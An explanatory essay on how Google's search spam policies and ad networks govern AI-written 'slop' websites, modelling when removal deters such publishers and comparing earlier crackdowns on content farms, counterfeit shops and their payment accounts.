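# Search Engine and Ad Network Spam Policies as Governance of Automated Publishing

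## How automated publishing earns money and who can stop it

Search engines and advertising networks publish rules about which websites they will show to readers and which they will pay. Their spam rules cover old tricks such as hidden text and bought links, as well as websites on which a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes the articles. Few of these websites have a loyal readership. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of sites with mostly machine-generated prose, found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of them, against 8.6% of other sites. The owners of the machine-written sites seem to earn money from people who visit once and see some ads. A company that controls the searches or the ads can therefore close such a business without a court or regulator. Governments have started to legislate on parts of the same conduct, but it is unclear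 whether their laws or the companies' rules have more effect.

### From page to payment

An automated publisher can earn money from a page on how long boiled eggs keep. A program picks the question because people type it into search engines, prompts a language model to write about a thousand words for a cent or so, and posts the text to a website. Google's crawler, the software that collects pages from the web, copies the page into the index, the store from which Google draws its results. A reader may find the page by searching for boiled eggs, or may tap on it in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, without having searched for it. As the page loads, code from an ad network offers the page's ad spaces to advertisers, whose software bids for them in a fraction of a second. This automated sale is called programmatic advertising. The network takes a cut and pays the publisher the rest.

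Google often supplies both the search traffic and the ads. AdSense, its ad network for publishers large and small, appeared on 16.9% of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan examined, while a group of more selective ad companies appeared on 3.7%. The largest cluster they found under one AdSense account had 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, and more than 290,000 posts in total.

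Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers, used the same chain with better-known publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company bought established publications, such as *Space Daily* and *VegOut*, and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 it boasted of more than 50 million page views a month, more than NPR, the American public radio network, according to A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*. Most of the readers seem to have come from Google.

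When the two reporters approached Google, it gave them a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. That appeared to change only after their story ran on September 17, 2026. Within two weeks, the company they had reported on had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). This is only one case, but Google had the power to act throughout, and bad press seems to have prompted it to do so.

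### Content agents and reviewed writing

A content agent is software that chooses topics, writes and publishes with little or no human review of each item. In 2024, a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site, paid a total of $365.63, including a freelancer's fee, for a news website run by one. The site published 53 articles on June 17 of that year with no further effort from the reporter.

Plenty of AI writing has a person responsible for each item, such as a journalist who drafts with a language model and then checks every claim. He and Govindan make a related distinction between sites whose prose is mostly generated, with little human input, and sites where a person writes and a model polishes. Their distinction concerns who wrote the text, whereas the definition of a content agent concerns who checked it. An editor could in principle approve every page of a wholly machine-written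 site. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person has checked a site's text. Brown Brothers admitted, to varying degrees, that AI assisted its writers, and the reporters concluded that much of the output was entirely generated. Neither the admission nor the conclusion shows how many articles a person read before publication.

Review matters for the economics because it costs far more than the writing. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of propaganda, sets out the comparison. Let w be the hourly wage, L_h the number of posts a person writes in an hour, L_r the number a person can review in an hour, and c the machine's cost per post. A human post costs w/L_h and a reviewed machine post costs c + w/L_r, so the machine is cheaper whenever

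c + w/L_r < w/L_h.

When c is close to zero, that holds whenever people review faster than they write. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and checks ten pages an hour, review costs $2 a page. Generating the text costs perhaps $0.05 a page, so a publisher who skips review cuts the total cost per page to about one fortieth.

### Who can break the chain

Five parties can interrupt the flow of readers or money, and they differ a good deal in how much damage they can do.

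- The search engine can rank a page lower or drop it from the index. The site stays online but loses its searchers. Google can also keep a site out of Discover, and Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, reports from Google's own slides that the feed now uses Search's signals for "AI slop" (low-quality generated content) as well as an eligibility check for policy violations.

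- The ad network can stop placing ads on a site or close the owner's account. Closing the account hits every site that pays into it, including sites that the search engine has not yet noticed.

- The advertiser can refuse to buy, by excluding named sites or by bidding only on an approved list. Buyers vary in how well they do this. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), from the American advertisers' trade association, scores the better half of its participants at 54.0% on an index of productive ad spending and the rest at 32.1%. One advertiser's refusal does little harm to a site, though, because another bidder can take the space, perhaps at a lower price.

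- The web host can take the whole site offline, which no search engine can do. But an owner with a copy of the files can usually move to another host quickly, and hosts have little reason to read what their customers publish.

- The state can fine or prosecute the publisher. It can also order the other four to act, or forbid them to. Its difficulty is finding the publisher, who may live in another country and sign articles with invented names.

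The search engine and the ad network are in the strongest position to stop automated publishing, because a publisher can replace a host in days but has few substitutes for Google.

### The instruments, and why people call them governance

A core update is a broad, announced change to how Google ranks all pages. A site can lose half its visitors after one without having broken any rule, simply because Google now rates other pages higher. A spam update changes the automated systems Google uses to find breaches of its spam policies. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) collects reports suggesting that the August 2026 spam update caught mass-produced AI articles in particular. Site owners may struggle to tell the two kinds of update apart when they coincide. In March 2024, Google announced a core update and three new spam policies in a single post (Google,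 2024). One of those policies prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them.

Recovery from a spam update is slow. Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a trade news site, reproduced guidance that a site may improve if Google's systems learn "over a period of months" that it complies.

In a manual action, a Google reviewer finds a breach and then demotes the content or removes it from the results, according to Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*. Google notifies the owner, who can repair the site and file a reconsideration request. If the finding is "pure spam", the owner has to deal with the whole site rather than a few pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Official FAQ On Pure Spam Manual Action*. Removal from the index is the heaviest penalty a search engine has.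 The ad network's equivalent is demonetisation, after which the articles stay up and may keep their readers but earn nothing from ads.

People who write about the internet call private rules like these governance because, like a legal system, they involve rule-making, detection, sanction and appeal. Google's published spam policies include all four. Google defines each offence and gives examples. It looks for breaches with automated systems, human reviewers and reports from users. Offending sites "may rank lower in results or not appear in results at all." Owners can ask for reconsideration. The site reputation policy covers outside content that a trusted site hosts mainly to lend it the site's ranking, and some owners sanctioned under that policy can take the dispute to mediation after reconsideration.

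The comparison with law is imperfect because Google writes the rules, enforces them and decides reconsideration requests itself. It also reserves the right to act against spam practices it has not listed. Most enforcement involves no human decision. Google says its automated systems catch "the vast majority of spam", and its removal team handles the rest. A publisher penalised by a reviewer is notified and can request reconsideration, but one demoted by a spam update has to guess what was wrong, change the site and wait.

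### When removal deters

Whether any of this discourages a publisher depends on what the publisher stands to lose. Let C be the cost of setting up a site, R its monthly income and h the chance each month that it is removed and earns nothing more. Income is pages × visits per page × income per visit. Assume that the first month always pays. The site is still earning in the second month with probability 1 − h, in the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on, and the expected number of paid months is

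1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h.

Expected profit is therefore R/h − C. Removal makes the site a losing bet only when h exceeds R/C.

A hypothetical site has 10,000 pages, each page gets 10 visits a month, and 1,000 visits bring in $5. That is 100,000 visits a month, so R is $500. If the pages cost $10 each, as cheap human writing might, C is $100,000 and the threshold is 0.5% a month. The site has to last 200 months, nearly 17 years, to earn that back, so even a slight risk of removal wipes out the profit. If the pages cost $0.05 each, C is $500 and the threshold is 100%. Even if Google removed every such site at the end of its first month, the owner would break even. If the pages cost less than $0.05 each, the owner would still profit, so no rate of removal would be a deterrent.

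If an owner rebuilds after each removal, at a cost of C and with probability h each month, the expected monthly profit is R − hC. This turns negative when h exceeds R/C, the same threshold as before.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first month always pays, which an ad network could change. If the network pays in arrears and keeps the last m months' income when it closes an account, expected profit becomes R(1 − h)^m/h − C. With one month withheld, the threshold for the five-cent site falls from 100% to 50%. The same formula covers a new site that waits m months for its first readers, because Google may remove it before it has earned anything. A six-month wait lowers the threshold to 22%. This may be part of the appeal of buying an established publication, which has readers from the first day.

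Linked accounts change the result more. If an owner runs 18 sites on one ad account, as in the cluster above, and the network closes the account when it catches any one of them, the monthly chance of losing everything is 1 − (1 − h)^18. If detections are independent, a 5% risk for each site becomes a 60% risk for the group. Linking accounts does not by itself make the five-cent case unprofitable, because the owner still recovers the costs in the first month. Combined with withholding one month's pay, it lowers the threshold to 3.8% per site.

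The table shows the monthly risk of removal above which a site loses money. The $2.05 column is for machine-written text that a person reviews.

| Illustrative case | $10 a page | $2.05 a page | $0.05 a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.5% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Traffic down by 34% | 0.33% | 1.6% | 66% |
| Last month's pay withheld | 0.5% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Six months before first income | 0.49% | 2.1% | 22% |
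| 18 linked sites, last month's pay withheld | 0.03% | 0.13% | 3.8% |

Lower traffic reduces the threshold in proportion, so a core update can discourage a publisher without removing anything. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across websites that use the analytics firm Chartbeat, and those from Discover fell by 15%. Referrals from chatbots did not come close to making up for the loss.

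### Real costs and real income

Five cents a page is, if anything, too high. He and Govindan built 1,172 test sites on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page at 15 pages a site. List prices also support a lower figure. AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment, and a page of about 1,100 words takes about 1,500 tokens. Google charges $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026 and $7.50 after that, so a page now costs just over half a cent. Gemini 4 Neon, a top model, costs $27 per million at Google Cloud, or four cents a page. Fortune (2026) lists prices from $3.96 per million for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro at peak hours, and half that at other times, to $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, or 7.5 cents a page. Models that reason before they answer use more tokens and cost somewhat more.

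With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 10,000 pages would cost about $56, which the site in the example would earn back in three or four days. The rest of the set-up now costs more than the text. Commercial AI site builders charge $20 to $120 a site, according to He and Govindan. If the owner instead spends the $365.63 that 404 Media's reporter paid for a working site, C comes to about $422, still less than a month's income. These low costs don't apply to a publisher that buys an established title, because C then includes the purchase price, which is lost if Google stops sending readers.

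The $10 for a human page is a guess, but the example's assumption that it costs 200 times as much as an automated page is about right. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) put the expected cost of a short social media post at $0.0006 to $0.0024 if fully automated and $0.44 if written by a human, which is roughly 180 to 730 times as much.

Income is harder to estimate. AdSense had a measure of earnings per 1,000 ad sessions, but Google announced on its *Ad session RPM* help page that it would retire such metrics from September 2025. The number of ads a visitor sees is easier to find. Playwire, an ad company, counted 113.6 billion ads over 28.6 billion page views and 8.8 billion visits in its *State of Publisher Ad Revenue 2026* (2026), or about four ads a page and 13 a visit. At that rate, the example's $5 per 1,000 visits amounts to about 39 cents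 per 1,000 ads. A site whose visitors read one page and leave would need about $1.25 per 1,000 ads to earn the same.

Ad rates vary by site and country, so the $5 is an assumption. If it is too low, removal deters owners even less. At $1 per 1,000 ads and 13 ads a visit, the site would earn $1,300 a month, and no rate of removal would deter an owner whose pages cost less than 13 cents each. Prices may be steadier than the number of ads sold. In Britain, the average price per ad rose by 0.9% in the year to early 2026 while publishers' revenue fell by 18.6%, according to ExchangeWire's *Pubstack's Q1 2026 State of Programmatic Benchmark* (2026).

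The model also leaves out running costs, which must be subtracted from R every month and, for some owners, include bought traffic. These costs can still be small. A producer of automated YouTube videos told Fortune (2025) that his channels took in $40,000 to $60,000 a month against costs of about $6,500, mostly for small teams overseeing them. The magazine also saw payout records showing large monthly earnings from individual channels. Video pays differently from web pages, but this is the kind of margin the model predicts when production costs almost nothing.

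The least reliable number in the example is ten visits per page. Most of 10,000 generated pages may get none, and with one visit per page a month, R is $50 and the threshold for five-cent pages drops to 10%. Even so, the ad-measurement firm DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many AI slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts the firm's tally of monthly ad requests from these sites, which rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. Ad requests don't measure revenue, and DoubleVerify sells protection against such sites. Its tally also looks incomplete. At four ads a page, the 50 million monthly views that Brown Brothers claimed would alone produce 200 million ads, more than the January total.

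## Two earlier crackdowns, on content farms and on counterfeit shops

Google faced mass-produced web pages long before language models could write them. Around 2010, many came from content farms, businesses that publish large numbers of cheap pages to catch search traffic and sell advertising. Google responded by changing its rankings. In the same years, sellers of counterfeit handbags, pills and software were filling search results with links to their shops. Brands, courts and card companies also acted against these sellers, and researchers measured the effects unusually well.

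### How Demand Media made its articles

Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006, was the best-known content farm. Its software picked out popular search terms and matched them with keywords that advertisers were paying for, according to WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. It then estimated what an article on the subject would earn. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* gives the example of an article on planting tomatoes, which might be projected to earn a certain amount from ads over several years. Demand Media aimed to commission only pieces with a predicted return above a set minimum, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2011, the company's annual report to investors.

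Some freelancers checked the proposed titles, and others claimed them online. Poynter put the pay at $15 an article and $20 a video. One writer, an adjunct professor interviewed by MediaShift (2010), chose easy titles and made himself finish at least three an hour, for about $45. More than 7,000 writers produced 5,000 articles and videos a day. The company said that editors also checked the copy, facts and references. Software chose the topics, as it does in a content agent, but people did the writing and at least some of the reviewing.

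Demand Media got many of its readers and many of its ads from Google. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) pointed to this conflict of interest before the company went public in January 2011.

### What Panda changed

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a ranking change later known as Panda, after the Google engineer Navneet Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. It would lower the rankings of sites that copied from others, added little or were "just not very useful." Google didn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule, so Panda was closer to a core update, such as the November 2026 update, than to a spam update.

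Panda's first round missed its most famous target, Demand Media's largest site, eHow. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported that eHow's visibility score from the search analytics firm Sistrix rose from 270 to 310, while rivals such as Mahalo fell. On April 11, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on which sites people had blocked. According to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm goes global, incorporates user feedback* (2011), this round affected only about 2% of US queries, but eHow was among the losers. SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?* suggests that eHow had enough decent pages and press coverage that Google could not easily demote it without hurting other sites, until Google had the blocking data. This is an outsider's guess, though it fits the timing. In August, Google extended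 Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

Estimates of the damage vary a lot. Adweek's *Demand Media* reported that Sistrix put the fall in eHow's search visibility at 66%, a figure eHow's owner called "significantly overstated". Hitwise, another analytics firm, found that the share of people leaving Google for a Demand Media site fell by 40% between early January and mid-April. ComScore counted 75.5 million visitors to the company's sites in January and just under 57 million in July, a fall of about a quarter. Sistrix measured rankings, Hitwise measured visits from Google, and ComScore measured visitors from any source, so it makes sense that the losses shrink in that order.

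Demand Media's share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October, well before revenue suffered. First-quarter revenue was 48% higher than a year earlier, according to Associated Press' *Demand Media 1Q results ease worries about Google* (2011), and full-year revenue rose by 28% to $324.9 million, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*. By the fourth quarter, though, revenue growth had slowed to 15%, and the company lost $6.4 million, compared with a profit of $1 million a year earlier. About $132 million of the year's revenue came from outside the content business, mainly from registering domain names, which Panda could not affect.

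Panda hurt Demand Media because the company paid for its articles up front and waited years for the return. Suppose an article costs $15 and would earn $18 over its life. If it loses a quarter of its traffic, it earns only $13.50, and the company should not commission it. Demand Media halved its spending on cheap how-to articles, roughly as this arithmetic suggests. If the article had cost five cents, the same loss of traffic would not have changed the decision.

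Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011), in *Fashion Crimes*, provide an independent measure of Panda's effect, because they were already collecting search results when Google launched it. They were tracking sites that copied scraps of text about trending topics and surrounded them with ads. These sites took up 3.1% of Google's top ten results for trending searches before the change and 0.47% afterwards. Their estimated visits from Google fell by 47%, while those from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11%. The researchers estimated the sites' combined income at $106,000 a month before the change and $74,000 after, so the owners kept about 70% of it. Panda may not explain all of the decline in Google's results, since these sites' share of Yahoo's top ten also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%.

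### Sites wrongly hit, and where the business went

Nobody seems to have counted the sites that Panda demoted by mistake. Google's best evidence of accuracy was that the change caught 84% of the several dozen domains that users of a Chrome extension blocked most often. That figure covers only the worst offenders and gives no error rate for other sites. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* mentions smaller sites, some with a lot of ads, whose pages had dropped in the results or vanished from them. Google's April post directed unhappy owners to its quality guidelines and a help forum. Owners could ask for advice on the forum, but Google did not notify them of a specific fault that they could contest.

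Demand Media deleted thousands of overlapping articles, required expertise from its how-to writers and moved money into video and humour that people might share on social networks. Google provided some of the new money through a programme to make premium videos for YouTube, which the company joined in late 2011. Advertising and content arrangements with Google supplied 29% of Demand Media's revenue in 2010 and 33% in 2011, or roughly $73 million and $107 million. Google had demoted eHow in search while paying its owner more than before. The advertising contract for eHow ran until 2014.

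eHow did not recover. Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* gives its US audience as 70.5 million in March 2011 and 46.3 million in September 2013, although over such a period Panda is unlikely to be the only cause.

Moore and colleagues worried that owners of ad-filled sites would turn to fake antivirus software, which frightens visitors into paying for a useless program. They estimated that it earned about $1.25 per exposed visitor, compared with 2.3 cents per visit from ads. They did not observe anyone making the switch.

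### Counterfeit shops in the search results

In 2014, seven of the ten Google results for "cheap louis vuitton" led to shops selling fakes. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) reports an eight-month study of how such shops reached customers and whether anyone could stop them. The sellers mostly broke into innocent websites and planted pages called doorways. These pages used cloaking, which means they showed Google's crawler a page stuffed with search terms but sent shoppers who clicked on the result to the shop.

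Every day, the researchers ran 100 searches for each of 16 brands or product groups. They fetched the top 100 results both as a crawler and as a shopper, and compared the two versions. They also ran the code on some pages, because many sellers sent crawlers and shoppers the same page but used code to display a shop over it. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, on 27,000 doorway domains that led to 7,484 shops. For the five worst-affected brands, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at some point.

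The researchers next tried to work out which shops belonged together. They labelled 491 pages by hand with the campaign behind each one, using clues such as shared payment processing and customer support. They then trained a classifier on the pages' HTML, since campaigns tend to reuse their own templates. The classifier predicted a campaign for each remaining page, and the researchers checked the most confident predictions, added them to the training data and repeated the process. On labelled pages it had not seen, the classifier was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. It tied 58% of the poisoned results, but only 11% of the shops, to 52 campaigns.

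The researchers estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which ran in sequence. If one test order gets the number 1,000 and another gets 1,071 a week later, other people have opened 70 orders in between, or ten a day. This is an upper bound on sales, because a shop assigned the number before the customer entered card details, and some customers would have given up. The researchers opened 1,408 test orders at 290 shops. In addition, 647 shops had left their visitor statistics public, and at one they examined closely, about one visit in 151 led to an order.

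### Google's demotions and the courts' seizures

A campaign's sales rose and fell with its presence in the search results, which suggests that demotion works when it goes far enough. The clearest case is a campaign the researchers called KEY, which had 1,980 doorways. Most of its results dropped out of the top 100 in December 2013, its orders soon slowed, and its shops later stopped processing purchases. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the doorways or the operators had stopped promoting them. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds of results further down and its orders stayed high, so pushing a seller off the first page was apparently not enough to reduce its sales.

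Google also put a warning, "This site may be hacked", beside some results, but only on 2.5% of the poisoned ones. It usually labelled a site's home page and left the planted pages unmarked. Even if Google had labelled every poisoned result on those sites, the warning would have covered less than 4% of all poisoned results. The doorways it did label had been in the results for an average of 13 to 32 days before the warning appeared, and shoppers could still click through.

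The brands' lawyers asked judges for control of the shops' domain names, often hundreds or thousands at a time, and replaced each shop with a legal notice. Court papers from two firms that did this work list almost 40,000 domains seized in about two and a half years. However, the researchers saw only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study seized, or 3.9%. In a note to a revised version, Wang and colleagues say they do not expect their method to catch every seizure, so the true share may be higher.

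When a brand seized the domain of a counterfeit British Abercrombie shop in February 2014, the shop's orders dropped immediately, but within 24 hours the campaign behind it had pointed its doorways to a new domain. The campaign's other shops carried on as before. Sellers redirected customers from 187 of the 290 seized shops to new ones, on average within 7 days for shops seized by one law firm and 15 days for those seized by the other. Lawyers later seized 81 of the replacements. One seller of fake Chanel bags had moved to a second domain before the brand seized the first.

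In the study, Google acted faster than the courts but less forcefully. Its labels appeared after two to five weeks and left the shop open, while seizures took seven to ten weeks and closed the domain. Seizure was also expensive, since a domain costs a few dollars and the legal process to seize it costs 50 to 100 times as much. The brands had little choice but to target the shops, because most doorways were on innocent owners' websites. Google can demote those pages without taking anyone's property.

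The study probably understates what Google achieved, since its data omit doorways that never reached the top 100, perhaps because Google had caught them. The 2.5% figure therefore measures how widely Google applied the warning label and is little guide to how many doorways it demoted.

### Cutting off the merchant account

A counterfeiter who can replace a domain in a day still needs a bank that will take the customer's card payment. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied these payments over two years. They looked at 40 programmes, each of which handled payments and deliveries for many independent advertisers, who brought in customers through spam or search in return for a commission. Twenty-five of the programmes sold pharmaceuticals and 15 sold counterfeit software. The researchers attempted 676 purchases and completed 429, and the card records showed which bank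 had accepted the money. Thirty banks appeared in the records, but twelve handled most of the pharmacy purchases.

Brands could use the same method against counterfeit shops. An investigator bought a product, traced the merchant account that let the seller accept cards, and complained to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to act or risk a fine. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. This was private enforcement under the card networks' contracts, although a White House official responsible for intellectual property had helped negotiate the arrangement.

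McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after accounts went out of use, with and without a complaint:

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another. These numbers are weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business, because purchases stopped about as often without a complaint. The small difference comes from software, where no later purchase succeeded in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Among pharmacies, complaints did not raise the failure rate. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers recognised the researchers and refused their orders.

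The sellers' messages to each other make the evidence on software much stronger. One large software company had pursued every programme and then every replacement account. In November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a forum member reported that all such programmes had closed, but at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other brands' software. One pharmacy advertiser complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm," but the pharmacies faced a less thorough campaign and mostly kept trading.

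A merchant account is harder to replace than a domain. Few banks accept high-risk sellers, and finding a new bank can take weeks. The seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller vanishes, so it commonly holds back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller that loses its account may also lose this money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million. The bank risks fines and, ultimately, losing its right to serve merchants, so it has reason to turn away a seller that will bring more complaints.

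Sellers adapted with difficulty. Some demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, and one advertiser estimated that only 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised the payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Attempts to sell software for PayPal or Bitcoin payments reportedly failed. Park (2016) later found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment interventions could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

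### How far this carries over to ad accounts

The payment cases suggest that an ad network could do more damage to an automated publisher than a search engine could, but Google never used that power against Demand Media, whose ad contract continued after Panda. Demand Media warned investors that if Google ended the agreements, the company might not find another ad provider in time or on acceptable terms.

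Ad accounts are even easier to attack than merchant accounts, for two reasons. First, an investigator doesn't have to buy anything, because the ad code on a page can reveal the account behind it, which is how He and Govindan linked their 18 sites. Second, the network may hold more of the owner's money. A bank that holds back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days eventually has 0.3 to 0.6 of a month's revenue, while a network that pays one month in arrears has a full month's. But the sums are much smaller. The site with 100,000 visits a month in the earlier example would forfeit $500, which would hardly deter someone who can rebuild it for about the same amount.

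An ad network has less incentive than a bank to drop a bad customer. A bank that keeps a bad merchant may have to pay refunds and fines, whereas an ad network earns a cut from every ad on a bad site. Moore and colleagues found Google ads on 81% of their ad-filled sites. After Panda, sites with Google's ads lost 41% of their visits from Google search, while the rest lost 93%. The researchers doubted that Google had protected its own income, since the sites with its ads lost more visits in absolute terms. That is weak evidence, because those sites had eight times as many visits to begin with. The gap in percentages could still have an innocent cause, such as a difference in quality between the two groups.

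A dull article is also less likely to draw a persistent complaint. The software company had a trademark, lost sales to the counterfeiters and was willing to chase them from bank to bank. If the article is original, it infringes no trademark, and although advertisers have some reason to object to paying for ads beside it, each loses very little.

The biggest difference is probably how easily a publisher can find another payer. Visa could threaten every bank in its network, so a seller that changed banks remained under the same rules. A publisher expelled from AdSense can apply to a rival network that Google does not control. Many automated publishers may not need AdSense, since most of the machine-written sites in He and Govindan's survey did not use it. Some of those sites may earn nothing, but the rest already have another source of income.

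## Google's rule against scaled content since 2024

Since March 2024, Google has had a spam policy that covers much of what content agents do. The policy doesn't require a person to check anything, but Google's advice to site owners has moved closer to such a requirement. In October 2026, Google told them that reviewing AI text before publication was "critical".

### What the policy replaced

For years, Google's guidelines prohibited automatically generated content. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google narrowed the rule in April 2022 to content intended to manipulate rankings. That same month, Google's John Mueller was still telling site owners that text from machine learning tools broke the guidelines. After ChatGPT came out that November, Google needed to state more clearly whether it allowed such text.

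In February 2023, Google (2023) wrote that using automation mainly to manipulate rankings was spam but that other uses were not, and that websites had long used automation for sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts. The rule still applied only to automated pages. A publisher who paid someone to tidy up machine-written text could argue that the result was no longer automatic. The rule also did not cover publishers who paid people to write bad articles, so it would not have applied to Demand Media and its thousands of freelancers.

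In late November 2023, a marketer named Jake Ward boasted of an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting pages to rank well). He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. By mid-December, Causal's traffic was down to 190,000 visits, from about 610,000 in early October, according to figures that Rijo takes from The Decoder, a technology news site. This drop came before the new policy existed, and outsiders can't tell whether Google penalised the site or simply ranked it lower.

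Google announced its policy on scaled content abuse on March 5, 2024. Google stopped considering how publishers made their pages because it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content came purely from automation, according to its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). It now considers whether the pages' primary purpose is "manipulating Search rankings and not helping users."

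Google gives five examples, which have kept the wording that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced at the launch:

- using AI tools to generate many pages without adding value for users
- copying feeds, search results or other material into many pages of little value, perhaps after translating it or swapping in synonyms
- stitching together content from other web pages without adding anything
- creating several sites to hide how much content there is
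- creating many pages that contain search terms but make little sense to a reader

The 18 sites on eggs and other narrow subjects that He and Govindan traced to one AdSense account may fit the first and fourth examples. But the fourth requires an intent to hide, and an owner who uses the same ad account for every site is making little effort to do that.

### Purpose and value

Google can't observe a publisher's purpose, so it has to infer it from the pages. Wanting to rank well proves little, since almost every commercial publisher chooses some topics because people search for them. In practice, the test probably depends mostly on whether the pages are useful.

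Suppose one site has 10,000 machine-written pages on cooking eggs, based on timings that its owner measured and nobody else has published. Another has 10,000 pages that people wrote by paraphrasing the top search results. As written, the policy allows the first site and prohibits the second. Human review is not part of the test, although a reviewer might have noticed that the second site added nothing new.

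Rijo points out that Google has never published a page count or publication rate that triggers the policy. A published limit would be easy to evade, since a content agent could stay just below it and its owner could open another site. Without one, an honest publisher with a large site cannot know how close it is to a breach.

Google's handbook for its quality raters, who score samples of search results, gives some idea of how it applies the test. Google tells raters to look at several pages of a suspect site and give the lowest rating if the site consists of mass-produced pages without value, even if they can't tell how the owner made them. Google uses the scores to judge whether its ranking systems work, and they don't directly change a site's ranking.

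Google detects violations mainly with SpamBrain, its machine learning system for finding spam. The most serious category of manual action, now labelled "major spam problems", includes scaled content abuse and cloaking. A site owner who receives such an action has to delete the offending pages or tag them so that Google leaves them out of Search.

Google's rules for publishers also prohibit its ads on pages that break the search spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has rejected ads that lead to sites it has removed from Search through a manual action. One reviewer's decision can therefore deprive a publisher of search visitors, AdSense income and the ability to advertise through Google.

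Google introduced the policy with two others. One, on expired domains, prohibits practices such as buying a medical charity's lapsed web address and filling it with casino pages in the hope that the charity's reputation will help them rank. That rule doesn't cover a company such as Brown Brothers, which gets a similar advantage by buying established publications whose addresses haven't lapsed. Google says it generally assumes that new pages match the quality of the rest of a domain, which is probably why an old title is worth buying. The other policy, on site reputation abuse, doesn't fit this case either, because it concerns outside content and the buyer owns the site, so only the rule on scaled content could apply.

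Google has also tried to involve the companies that supply the tools. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its advice on preventing spam by users to "tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content, or web apps". This seems to include AI site builders that host their customers' pages.

### How human checking entered the guidance

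Google's staff recommended human oversight well before its documentation did. In August 2023, Danny Sullivan, then the company's public liaison for Search, wrote that AI content had "well-recognized issues" and that human oversight was therefore important, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, later said that content should be "human curated", meaning that someone with editorial oversight had confirmed it was correct. He did not expect the guidance on review to change soon, according to Search Engine Journal.

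Google changed its raters' handbook first. Since January 2025, it has asked raters to give the lowest score to AI-generated content made with little effort, originality or value. Search Engine Land (2025) reported this instruction and criticized Google for readily showing users its own AI-generated text in AI Overviews, the answers it places above search results.

On October 1, 2026, Google added three sentences to its guidance on AI content. The first two explain that language models predict likely words rather than retrieve facts, so their output may contain errors. In the third, Google calls it critical to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing. It also extends this review to page titles, the descriptions that appear in search results, image descriptions and the hidden labels that help search engines read a page. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck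 all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) cites comparisons by Search Engine Journal and a digital agency, which found that most of the page stayed the same, including the warning that publishing many AI pages without added value may break the spam policy.

Google said it rewrote the page to match the presentations its staff give at developer events, according to *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026). It announced no change to its rankings.

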